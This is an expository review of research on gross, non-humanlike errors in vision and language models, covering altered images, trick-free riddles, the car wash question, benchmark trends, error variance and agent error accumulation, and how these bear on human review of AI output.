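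The five models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. They were right about the altered animals only 2.1 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent of their wrong answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. Their average accuracy across all seven kinds of picture was 17 per cent. This average is slightly inflated because it includes unaltered optical illusions, for which the well-known answer is correct. Excluding them would lower it to about 13 per cent.

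People under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 per cent, and they could count an animal's legs almost perfectly after looking at it for two seconds. The models' errors in counting legs are therefore clearly non-humanlike. This is less certain for some of the other tasks. All five models failed every question about Go boards with a line added or removed, but people also find it tedious to count 18 or 20 lines.

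Vo and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each question five times. The models gave their most frequent answer 93 per cent of the time and rated their confidence at 91 per cent on average, but they were right only 18 per cent of the time. A user who repeated the questions or checked the models' confidence ratings would have had little warning of the errors.

A model can miss a fifth leg even when the part that processes the picture has registered it. Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model in which a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers and a language model uses these to answer. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's numbers could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95 per cent of the time. The complete model did no better than chance, and answered "4" for more than 99 per cent of the five-legged animals. The language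 model's knowledge of animals' usual number of legs outweighed the information from the encoder. Larger commercial models may fail for other reasons, but outsiders cannot examine them in this way to find out.

Removing the background raised average accuracy over all the tasks from 17 to 38 per cent. Instructions helped much less. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible added about two percentage points, and asking them to double-check their answers added about three. Two labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals from 10 to 61 per cent, but o4-mini reached only 8 per cent with the same help. Giving that hint also requires already knowing what is wrong with the picture.

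Ullman (2024) found a similar failure in *The Illusion-Illusion*, which tested vision-language models on pictures that resemble famous optical illusions but contain no illusion, such as two lines that look different in length and really are. The models often gave the answer that would be correct for the original illusion. Vo and colleagues found the same with GPT-4.1, which was right on 92 per cent of the original illusions but only 5 per cent of the altered ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, did better on the altered illusions than on the originals.

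The most recent models that Vo and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Grok 4, both came out in 2025. GPT-5 averaged 31 per cent, getting 85 per cent of the chess questions right but less than 5 per cent of the animals. Grok 4 averaged 18 per cent, no better than the older models. Several generations of models have appeared since then, and current ones may score differently. Training can at least partly fix the failure, since Moondream-2B, a tiny model trained specifically to count, got 74 per cent of the animals right.

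Although few people will ask a chatbot about a five-legged puma, some jobs involve looking for unusual cases, such as inspecting circuit boards for missing parts. A model that reports what is normally there would do well on nearly all the boards but fail on the ones with a part missing.

### Three objections

Some apparent errors come from faulty labels. Geirhos and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top ImageNet models by hand and found that nearly half were not mistakes. For instance, a picture may contain two objects with only one of them labelled. This is a serious problem for counting errors on ImageNet. Yet the human reviewers judged about 40 per cent of the mistakes obviously wrong, so the models did make gross errors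 on ordinary photographs, though rarely.

Faulty labels cannot explain the low kappa values either. If a person and a network both give the true answer but the label is wrong, both count as mistaken, which makes their errors look more alike than they are. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether better labels would make networks more robust. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and trained a new network on these labels, but it handled distorted images no better than one trained on the original labels. Faulty labels are also not a concern for the altered animals, because the researchers know how many legs they added.

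A second objection is that people are also easy to fool. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made small changes to photographs that were designed to mislead a group of networks. When people saw the pictures for about 70 milliseconds and had to choose between two classes, the changes made them choose the wrong one more often. So some of the difference between people and networks may come from the time people have to look. For human review, though, the relevant comparison is with a reviewer who has at least a few seconds, and two seconds were enough for the extra legs. The experiment is more worrying for workplaces where reviewers rush through hundreds of pictures.

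It is unclear whether larger models make fewer of these errors. In the 2021 comparison, more accurate models made errors more like people's on five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes. On the sketches, a few models trained on very large collections agreed with people more than with other networks. On the other twelve sets, greater accuracy did not make errors more humanlike. In the counting test, Vo and colleagues found that the larger version of each of two open models gave the usual but wrong answer more often than the smaller one (68 against 53 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, and 72 against 59 per cent for Pixtral). They suspect that larger models have memorised more about what things normally look like.

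## Language model failures on altered versions of familiar problems

An *altered problem* is a well-known problem changed slightly so that its usual answer is wrong. Language models often give the usual answer anyway, an error that resembles miscounting the legs of a five-legged dog.

The usual explanation, called the *retrieval explanation*, is that the model retrieves a memorised answer instead of working one out. A famous riddle appears on many web pages, nearly always followed by the same solution, so training a model to predict the next word makes that solution probable after any text that looks like the riddle. If somebody changes one detail, most of the words still match, and the stock answer can stay more probable than the right one. If this explanation is correct, the model's wrong answers should mostly be stock answers, and it should do worst on altered versions of the problems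 it has memorised best.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024) that language models are still shaped by their training to predict the next word, and do better when both the task and the right answer are common in text. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school maths problems and added irrelevant details. In one problem, a few of the kiwis a boy had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the small ones from the total. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies.

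### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle*, from June 2026, tests the explanation most directly. The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. In another original, six people each take one of the six eggs in a basket, but one egg is still in it because the last person took the basket as well. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

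Nine models answered each of the 60 riddles ten times, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Another model marked the answers and agreed closely with a human marker on a sample of 240. The models were right on 84.9 per cent of the real riddles but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. The hundred people in the study did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5 per cent of them right compared with 50.5 per cent of the real ones.

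The models' wrong answers also fit the retrieval explanation. About 91 per cent of their errors on the altered riddles came from answering a plain question as if it had a trick. The models did this on about half of the altered riddles, compared with 11.6 per cent for people.

| | Real riddles completed almost word for word (%) | Real riddles right (%) | Altered riddles right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
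| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| People | – | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the real riddles and worst on the altered ones. The table gives raw percentages. After a statistical adjustment for differences between the riddles, Opus 4.6 scores 30.1 per cent on the altered riddles and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 91.1 per cent.

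The first column comes from a memorisation test. The researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word, which it could hardly do without having seen the riddle before. All nine models completed the one that begins "I speak without a mouth". The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the real version and the less often it solved the altered one. When a model reproduced the text one standard deviation more closely, its odds of being right were 1.43 times as high on the real riddle and 0.76 times as high on the altered one. A model that would otherwise solve each version half the time would solve the real one about 59 per cent of the time and the altered one about 43 per cent of the time.

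That supports the retrieval explanation, but the effect is modest and memorisation cannot be the whole cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many of the riddles as Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered versions.

Overall, the models scored 67.9 per cent and the people 65.8 per cent. A reviewer who replaced every model answer with their own would do much better on the altered riddles but much worse on the real ones, and would get slightly fewer right in total. A sanity check could therefore beat a full review here, if the reviewer can tell the two kinds of riddle apart.

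The comparison has several weaknesses. All the models ran with their thinking mode off, so none worked as a reasoning model, while the people had as much time as they wanted. The instructions also asked for the answer before the explanation. People got three riddles of each kind in random order and could learn as they went that some had no trick, but the models got each riddle in a fresh conversation.

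The marking was also generous in places. In the main analysis, one reply counted as correct for the altered cowboy riddle was that the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday, which is needlessly elaborate but not wrong. When only the intended answers counted, the models still did much worse on the altered riddles.

### Logic puzzles with a new answer

An earlier test, *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), did include reasoning models. It used 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles, each variant having a different answer from the original. The best models were almost perfect on the originals. On the variants, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 59.7 per cent right, and its non-reasoning model GPT-4o got 29.5 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored close to o3, and five smaller open models scored between 22 and 50 per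 cent. Writing out the steps first seems to help, though o3 still failed on about two variants in five.

In one of the original problems, an ant starts on each corner of a triangle, picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The problem asks for the probability that any of the ants collide. They avoid each other only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible cases, so the answer is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still answered 3/4.

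In another variant, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters with loaded guns, and a room of lions that have not eaten for three days. In the traditional version, the lions have not eaten for years, so they are dead. One model still chose the lions in the variant, with the false justification that they would be dead or extremely weak after three days.

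The percentages probably overstate how often the models were absurdly wrong. "Randomly pick the clockwise direction" is odd English, and one model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is a reasonable guess. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also accepted only answers that meant the same as their own, even where another answer was plausible. They say the models did much worse than people on the variants, but without a measured human score it's hard to know how many of these errors are non-humanlike.

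### The car wash question

The car wash question resembles the very common question of whether to walk or drive somewhere nearby, to which the usual answer is to walk. It is not an altered version of a famous puzzle. It spread in February 2026 after a user of the social network Mastodon reported that four chatbots had recommended walking.

When Opper put the question to each of 53 models ten times, five always answered "drive" and 33 never did. Not all the "drive" answers showed understanding. In the first round, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

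The human baseline of 71.5 per cent on the same test comes from Opper, which sells software for running AI models, including tools meant to prevent failures like this one. The survey firm Rapidata collected the answers. The survey is still the only large human sample on the exact question, and people did about as well as GPT-5, which answered correctly seven times out of ten.

A right answer to a single question does not show whether the model took the car into account, since a model that always recommends driving would also pass. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, dealt with this by comparing questions that do and do not contain the hidden requirement. They began with seven open-weight models, whose exact word probabilities anyone can compute, and calculated a score for each question at distances *d* from 10 metres to 100 kilometres:

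*s*(*d*) = ln *p*(walk) − ln *p*(drive).

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. They computed it for trips to a car wash, where driving is always right, and for trips to a coffee shop, where the right answer depends on the distance. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance and would hardly change. None of the seven models behaved like this. In all of them the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both destinations, and the car wash only lowered the score by a roughly constant amount δ:

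*s*(*d*) for the car wash ≈ *s*(*d*) for the coffee shop + δ.

Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which gives the right answer because its general preference for walking is weak. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away is 0.9, which makes walking about two and a half times as probable as driving. For this model δ is −2.5, so its score for a car wash at that distance is about −1.6, which makes driving about five times as probable as walking.

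This result suggests a change to the retrieval explanation. The requirement does move the models towards driving, so the stock answer doesn't simply replace it. The requirement is one of several factors that affect their answer, and a short enough distance outweighs it.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. One version of each has a hidden requirement, and a small edit removes it from the other, for example by replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Ten models answered each version seven times. If *p*₁ is how often a model chooses the more demanding option when it is necessary, and *p*₀ how often it does so when it is not, then its selectivity is

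*S* = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

A model that always chooses the demanding option gets every question with a hidden requirement right but has a selectivity of zero. The human raters' selectivity was 0.87, the difference between how often they chose that option when the requirement applied (96.5 per cent) and when it didn't (9.8 per cent). The models ranged from 0.41 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only model to score higher than the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but in 18 per cent of its answers to the other versions it acted on a requirement that didn't apply.

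The models still did worst on questions like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination. They chose the demanding option in 73 per cent of these, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for the other kinds of requirement. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, from July 2026, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, including one for help carrying water in a slotted spoon and another for help refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining to go along with the request in 54.8 per cent of cases. The requests also contained numbers that could prompt a model to start calculating, and the models did worse on requests with more numbers.

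The models often noticed the problem but carried on anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this in 44 per cent of all cases and refused in only 27 per cent. The researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Each model gave a sound answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so here too the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to act on it. However, these requests have no human baseline, and some people might also start calculating before they noticed the slots in the spoon.

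### Medical exam questions

Bedi and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to medicine in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open). They replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct option. Someone who works out the diagnosis and doesn't find it in the list should choose the new option. A model that relies on a familiar link between the wording of the case and the wording of the answer may instead choose the next most familiar option. The models were less accurate on the altered questions.

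This test is closer to real work than a riddle is, but it supports the argument for sanity checks less than it may seem to. The new option is also harder for people, because they have to rule out every alternative instead of recognising the right one. A drop in accuracy therefore does not show that the errors are non-humanlike. To show that, researchers would need to compare the models with doctors answering the same altered questions. A reviewer could reject the advice to walk to a car wash at a glance, but many of these errors would be harder to spot because the wrong options in a medical exam are meant to be plausible.

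### Whether the questions are fair

People normally assume that a question has a point. One altered riddle describes a girl holding an open book and reading it, then asks how she is using it. Nobody would ask this in earnest, so it is natural to suspect a trick. *The Riddle Riddle* considers the objection that models are only being rational, since nearly everything phrased like a riddle does have a trick. It replies that, whatever this behaviour is called, the models do not check whether the question needs a trick answer.

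The human results are better evidence against this objection. People also know that riddles have tricks, and they still answered four in five altered riddles correctly. The objection has some force for the car wash question, because asking whether to walk implies that walking is possible, and some of the people who chose "walk" may have assumed the car was already there. It has less force for the paired questions, because both versions are phrased the same way and the raters had no trouble telling them apart.

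The human failures on the altered riddles are harder to dismiss because, as in the vendor's survey, people fell well short of the 95 per cent needed to call an error non-humanlike. Individual riddles might still meet that threshold, but a hundred people answered three altered riddles each, so only about ten people saw each one, which is too few to tell.

The paired questions provide the best evidence on this point, because Li and colleagues kept only those on which at least four of five raters agreed. They used the same ratings to calculate the raters' score, so that score, 96.5 per cent, is somewhat too high. The raters were also trained, paid and paying attention, which makes them unrepresentative of the general public but fairly similar to an employee whose job is to check a system's output.

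### Repairs by prompt

Many of these failures disappear after a small change to the prompt. When Jo instructed the model to set out the situation and the task first, success depended on how the model described the task. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful trials, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

A follow-up question also works. When the model answered the bare question wrongly and Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the owner walked, it corrected itself 95 per cent of the time. But the follow-up gives the answer away, and only a person who has already spotted the mistake would think to ask it. If anything, this supports the case for a human check, since the person only has to notice that something is wrong and the model can then correct the answer.

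Standing instructions are less reliable. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* attributes the collapse of Jo's method in a longer prompt to other instructions, such as "Lead with specifics", that made the model state its conclusion first. One response first advised walking, then worked through the steps correctly and noted that the car had to be there.

A prompt can also appear to work because it makes a model more cautious about everything. Li and colleagues tested four models with three general instructions, one of which was to list the conditions that the goal requires. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most salient thing in the question was unavailable hardly changed its answers where a requirement applied, but where none applied, the model became 31 percentage points more likely to act as if one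 did. A test with only questions like the car wash one would not have shown this harm.

### How the researchers chose the questions

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* selected requests much as Hendrycks and colleagues selected photographs for ImageNet-A. It had a strong model attempt each request, rewrote those the model handled too easily, and kept versions that produced failures. The paper acknowledges that its scores therefore don't indicate how models perform in everyday use.

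This limitation does not apply in the same way to the paired questions, because Li and colleagues fixed each batch, and recorded a digital fingerprint of it, before any model had answered a question in it. They selected questions on human agreement alone, and the models still missed more than a quarter of the requirements that an object be at the destination. However, the questions are invented, drafted by Claude and vetted by people. The results therefore show that current models fail on ordinary-looking requests that nobody picked to make them fail, but not what share of users' real requests are of this kind.

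## Whether scale and reasoning training remove absurd errors

The second premise of the argument is that gross, non-humanlike errors will persist as AI systems improve. A developer can fix a known error without removing the whole class it belongs to, and even the end of one class would not show that gross errors in everyday use had become rarer. People who deny the premise therefore need more evidence than the example they often give, a famous error that the latest model no longer makes.

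These claims need different evidence. Anyone can check whether a developer has fixed the car wash question by putting it to the new model twenty times. Researchers who want to know whether models still overlook unstated requirements need new questions of that kind, which no developer could have used in training. Finding out whether gross errors are becoming rarer in use requires someone to read the answers to a random sample of people's real questions, and to repeat this for each new generation of models. The argument for sanity checks depends mostly on this last kind, because reviewers work on ordinary cases.

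The number of errors can grow even as the error rate falls. If gross errors drop from one in 1,000 answers to one in 10,000 while people ask twenty times as many questions, the number of gross errors doubles.

### Rising scores on tests meant to be easy for people

SimpleBench consists of multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. *Simple Bench* (Philip, 2024) claimed that English speakers could score over 90 per cent, while leading models got less than half right. The human score later turned out to be 83.7 per cent, and the models have caught up with it.

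| Model | Date of version | SimpleBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 17.8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6 |
| People | – | 83.7 |

Progress was less smooth than the table suggests, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 56.7 per cent and its successor GPT-5.1 only 53.2. Doroshenko, who publishes a newsletter of benchmark results, recorded Claude Fable 5 taking first place on 11 June 2026 with a lead of 2.3 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score for Fable 5.1 comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), the browser company Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September, which Tabbit marks as unverified.

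It is too early to say that models have overtaken people on this test. The human score comes from nine people who each answered 25 random questions. Even if those 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, and Fable 5.1 leads by only three. A bigger problem for studying non-humanlike errors is that, on average, only about one person answered each question. The test has 213 questions, according to *SimpleBench*, a description by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Fable 5.1 still gets about 28 of them wrong, and nobody can tell from these data whether nearly everyone gets those 28 right.

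Models have improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, in which they play small games without being told the rules. They have to work out the rules by acting, make a plan and carry it out. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the test was released in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for comparing models, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent, but this comes from a different set-up with memory-management features that OpenAI designed, so it should not be compared with the score from March.

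These percentages depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people, not on the share of games won. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that players were originally compared with the second-best human. This made the scoring too sensitive to luck, since in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the best possible result. Human scores on such tests also need careful interpretation. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the 100 per cent listed for people on the previous version of the test should be about 53 per cent, based on the test's own technical paper.

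Both tests are good evidence that developers can fix failures that people have pointed out. They also give some support to the claim that whole classes of failure disappear. ARC-AGI-3 supports this claim more strongly because its games are meant to be new to the model. It is less clear how far the skill carries over to other tasks. Anthropic has not explained why Claude Opus 5 did so much better at these games than earlier models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives training aimed at this kind of task as a plausible reason.

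### The same model with and without reasoning

There is good reason to expect reasoning training to help, because it rewards only correct answers, and a model gets no reward for giving a stock answer to an altered problem. A model that writes out its steps also has a chance to correct an earlier mistake.

SimpleBench allows fairly direct comparisons of some models with and without reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.9 to 30.7 per cent in its reasoning version and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 from 26.3 to 39.6, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose only from 44.9 to 46.4. These gains may understate the value of reasoning because, according to Epoch AI, the standard prompt tells models to think step by step, partly to get models without reasoning training to reason. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models get a version without this instruction. Other factors also matter. The small reasoning model o1-mini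 scored 18.1 per cent, about the same as GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training, scored 34.5.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested three models with and without reasoning on sentences that work much like altered problems. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a model can work out who did what from the grammar or from knowing that dogs chase cats. "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same grammar, but familiar associations point to the wrong answer. They made the sentences harder by nesting up to six such clauses.

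Without reasoning, the models got about 80 per cent of the questions right at the first level and between 24 and 52 per cent at the sixth. Whether a sentence was plausible made little difference at the first two levels. From the third level on, the models did better on plausible sentences, and the gap grew to more than nine percentage points. So they seem to fall back on familiar associations when the grammar gets too hard.

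Reasoning improved accuracy, but the written steps still contained some of the same shortcuts. Some models also refused to report a relationship because it was implausible, or reasoned for too long. Most of the failures on deeply nested sentences are probably humanlike, since people get lost in them too. The human comparison is very small, with three people for each of eight sentences and no human data beyond the fourth level of nesting.

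Longer reasoning can also make models perform worse. On an easy question the first answer is usually right, so reconsidering it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, cite four studies from 2025 in which performance fell as models reasoned for longer. But in their own experiment, they asked models the same graduate-level science questions many times and found similar accuracy after longer than usual reasoning and after shorter reasoning. The wrong answers were less consistent after longer reasoning.

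### Larger models and easy questions

The best-known evidence that AI models can improve and still get easy questions wrong comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers also surveyed people about how hard such questions are and used the answers to build a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, where 40 means that respondents expect 40 per cent of people to fail.

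Larger models, and models with more training on instructions and human feedback, got more answers right, but they improved mostly on harder questions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on questions of medium and high difficulty but showed no clear gain on easy ones. None of the LLaMA models reached 60 per cent even on the easiest questions. Science was the only subject in which GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

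The models also became less likely to avoid a question. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as avoidant if the model refused, made excuses or wrote something that was not an answer at all. They then calculated what share of a model's failures were wrong answers:

*i* / (*a* + *i*),

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers and *a* the number of avoidant ones. If a model fails 40 questions and avoids 30 of them, the share is 25 per cent. If its successor fails only 30 but avoids just three, the share is 90 per cent, and the number of wrong answers has gone up from 10 to 27 although the model is more accurate. The share rose with both size and further training, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. This matters for human review because a person can see at once that a model has not answered, whereas a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

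People may also trust more capable models with more tasks. The earliest models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them for addition. Later models could often add numbers of 50 digits or more, which gave people reason to use them as calculators, but people still got a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92".

This study is weaker evidence for the second premise than its title suggests. It does not cover reasoning models or models that can use a calculator. Its "easy" questions may also not be easy enough. People expected nearly one person in five to fail the three-letter anagram "efe" (difficulty 18), so an error on it may be humanlike. Zhou and colleagues think developers' aims may explain much of the pattern, because training has tended to penalise hedging and to include ever harder material. If so, developers could change the pattern by changing their aims.

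Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They call these examples anecdotal. The examples show that reasoning training had not eliminated the failures by late 2024, but not whether it had made them less common.

Fixing an error in one case may not fix it in others. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report that biases which developers have reduced in one context often come back in another. They also discuss tests of whether a model understands that other people can hold false beliefs. GPT-3 largely failed these tests. GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard versions, but small changes to the wording can still make them fail. We would expect this pattern if developers had fixed the known questions and left part of the underlying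 weakness in place.

### Systematic and random errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a different problem from one that is usually right but occasionally slips. Hägele and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, separate the two by asking a model the same question at least 30 times. They split its error into a systematic part, which they call bias, and a random part, which they call variance:

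error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. The random share of the error, or "error-incoherence", is

variance / error.

Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model answers A nine times out of ten and B once. Its average answer is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the target is 1 for A and 0 for B. Using squared distances, we get

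bias² = (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02

variance = 0.9 × (0.1² + 0.1²) + 0.1 × (0.9² + 0.9²) = 0.18.

The total error is 0.20, and 90 per cent of it is random. If the model instead answers B nine times out of ten, the variance is still 0.18 but bias² is 1.62, so only 10 per cent of the error is random. The errors in the car wash answers that Jo collected were entirely systematic, since all twenty attempts failed. The paper's main results use a different measure of distance, but the researchers got similar results with squared distances.

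On a general knowledge test of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the share of error that was random fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, although that trend is noisy.

So as models grow, the errors they still make on easy questions tend to be ones they repeat. A repeated error is easier to find and train away, but a user cannot detect it by asking again. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the random part of the error shrank in proportion to the number of answers, but the systematic part did not change.

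*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that all the models were close to perfect, but models from different companies made identical errors on the hardest questions. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* ran twelve models three times each. Several did flawless work on one run and failed to complete the task on another, so a hospital that tried one of them only once might have concluded that it was perfect.

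Neither part of the formula measures how absurd an error is or whether people make it too. The Qwen3 test also classes a question as "easy" based only on whether the largest model reasoned briefly about it, which doesn't mean people would find it easy. The results are therefore better evidence of which errors developers are likely to find than of whether gross errors will disappear.

### How the choice of questions distorts the trend

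Song and colleagues note that researchers often start with a simple question that produces a striking failure and build a larger test around it. Some tests go further and select questions because models fail them. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of graduate-level questions from nearly 1,000 experts, the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). This selection made low scores almost inevitable. When they released the test in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent and o1, then OpenAI's most powerful model, scored 8 per cent.

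Selecting questions that a model failed can also make it appear to improve when it has not changed. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and its failures are random. A researcher asks every question once and builds a test from the 100 or so that the model fails, so its initial score on that test is zero. If the researcher runs the same model again, it will score about 90 per cent. If the model instead failed the same questions every time, it would score zero again. Real tests fall between these two cases, so part of the improvement after a test's release may come from random errors that did not recur.

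Publicity also distorts the trend. Once a failure is well known, developers can train on it, on copies of it and on people's discussions of it. An old test then measures how well they have dealt with known failures, and may make models look more reliable on other questions than they are. A new test may make them look less reliable than they are, because its makers have only just found the failures. Keeping the questions private, as SimpleBench does for most of its set, helps against copying, but developers can still train models on questions in the same style.

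Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now reach top scores within months on tests that were meant to stay hard for years. On Humanity's Last Exam, leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year. This record can be used to argue either that absurd errors are going away, because models keep mastering tests, or that they will persist, because there is always another test that models have not mastered. Neither pattern shows how often models make gross errors in ordinary use.

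Developers' priorities also affect which failures remain. In July 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol second out of 38 models on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. It ranked 59th out of 158 entries on the Bullshit Benchmark, with a "BS Detection Rate" of 27.3 per cent. The higher-ranked entries suggest that a better score was technically possible and that progress in mathematics had not produced one.

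A better study would start from a random sample of real requests, such as a month of questions to a company's support system. The researchers would fix the sampling rule before looking at any model's answers. They would run every model on each request several times, and give the same requests to several competent people to identify which errors were non-humanlike. Graders who did not know which model wrote each answer would then mark the gross errors.

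When a new model came out, the researchers would draw a fresh sample of requests made after its training ended and run both the new and old models on it. The new model could not have trained on those requests, and a change in what people ask would affect all the models alike.

The main obstacle to measuring whether gross errors are becoming rarer is cost. Researchers would need about 47,000 answers from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from one gross error in 1,000 answers to one in 2,000, at the usual level of significance. It is plausible that gross errors are becoming rarer in use, since models have become more accurate almost everywhere, but without such a study this is not established. There is much less support for the stronger claim that they will soon disappear.

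### Agents on long tasks

An *agent* is a language model that acts through software, for example by editing files or sending messages, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. Errors can accumulate over these steps. If an agent makes a gross error in one step out of 1,000, and the errors are independent, about 39 per cent of its 500-step tasks will contain at least one. A developer could halve the error rate per step and still see more tasks fail if customers then gave the agent tasks three times as long.

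Agents can notice and correct their own mistakes, so this calculation may be too pessimistic. But Hägele and colleagues found a related pattern in models repairing faults in real software. The more actions a model took, the larger the share of its error that was random. The pattern also held across attempts at the same repair, so task difficulty cannot fully explain it.

They looked for the cause in a simpler setting by training models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models ended up closer to the target. Their systematic error fell faster than their random error, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. The researchers expect that future systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour. They are extrapolating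 from a toy problem and a few models, and the effect of size in their results varied between tasks.

Averaging is also less useful for agents than for chatbots. A user can ask a chatbot the same question 32 times and take the most common answer, but an agent that has deleted a file or paid a bill usually cannot undo the action and try again.

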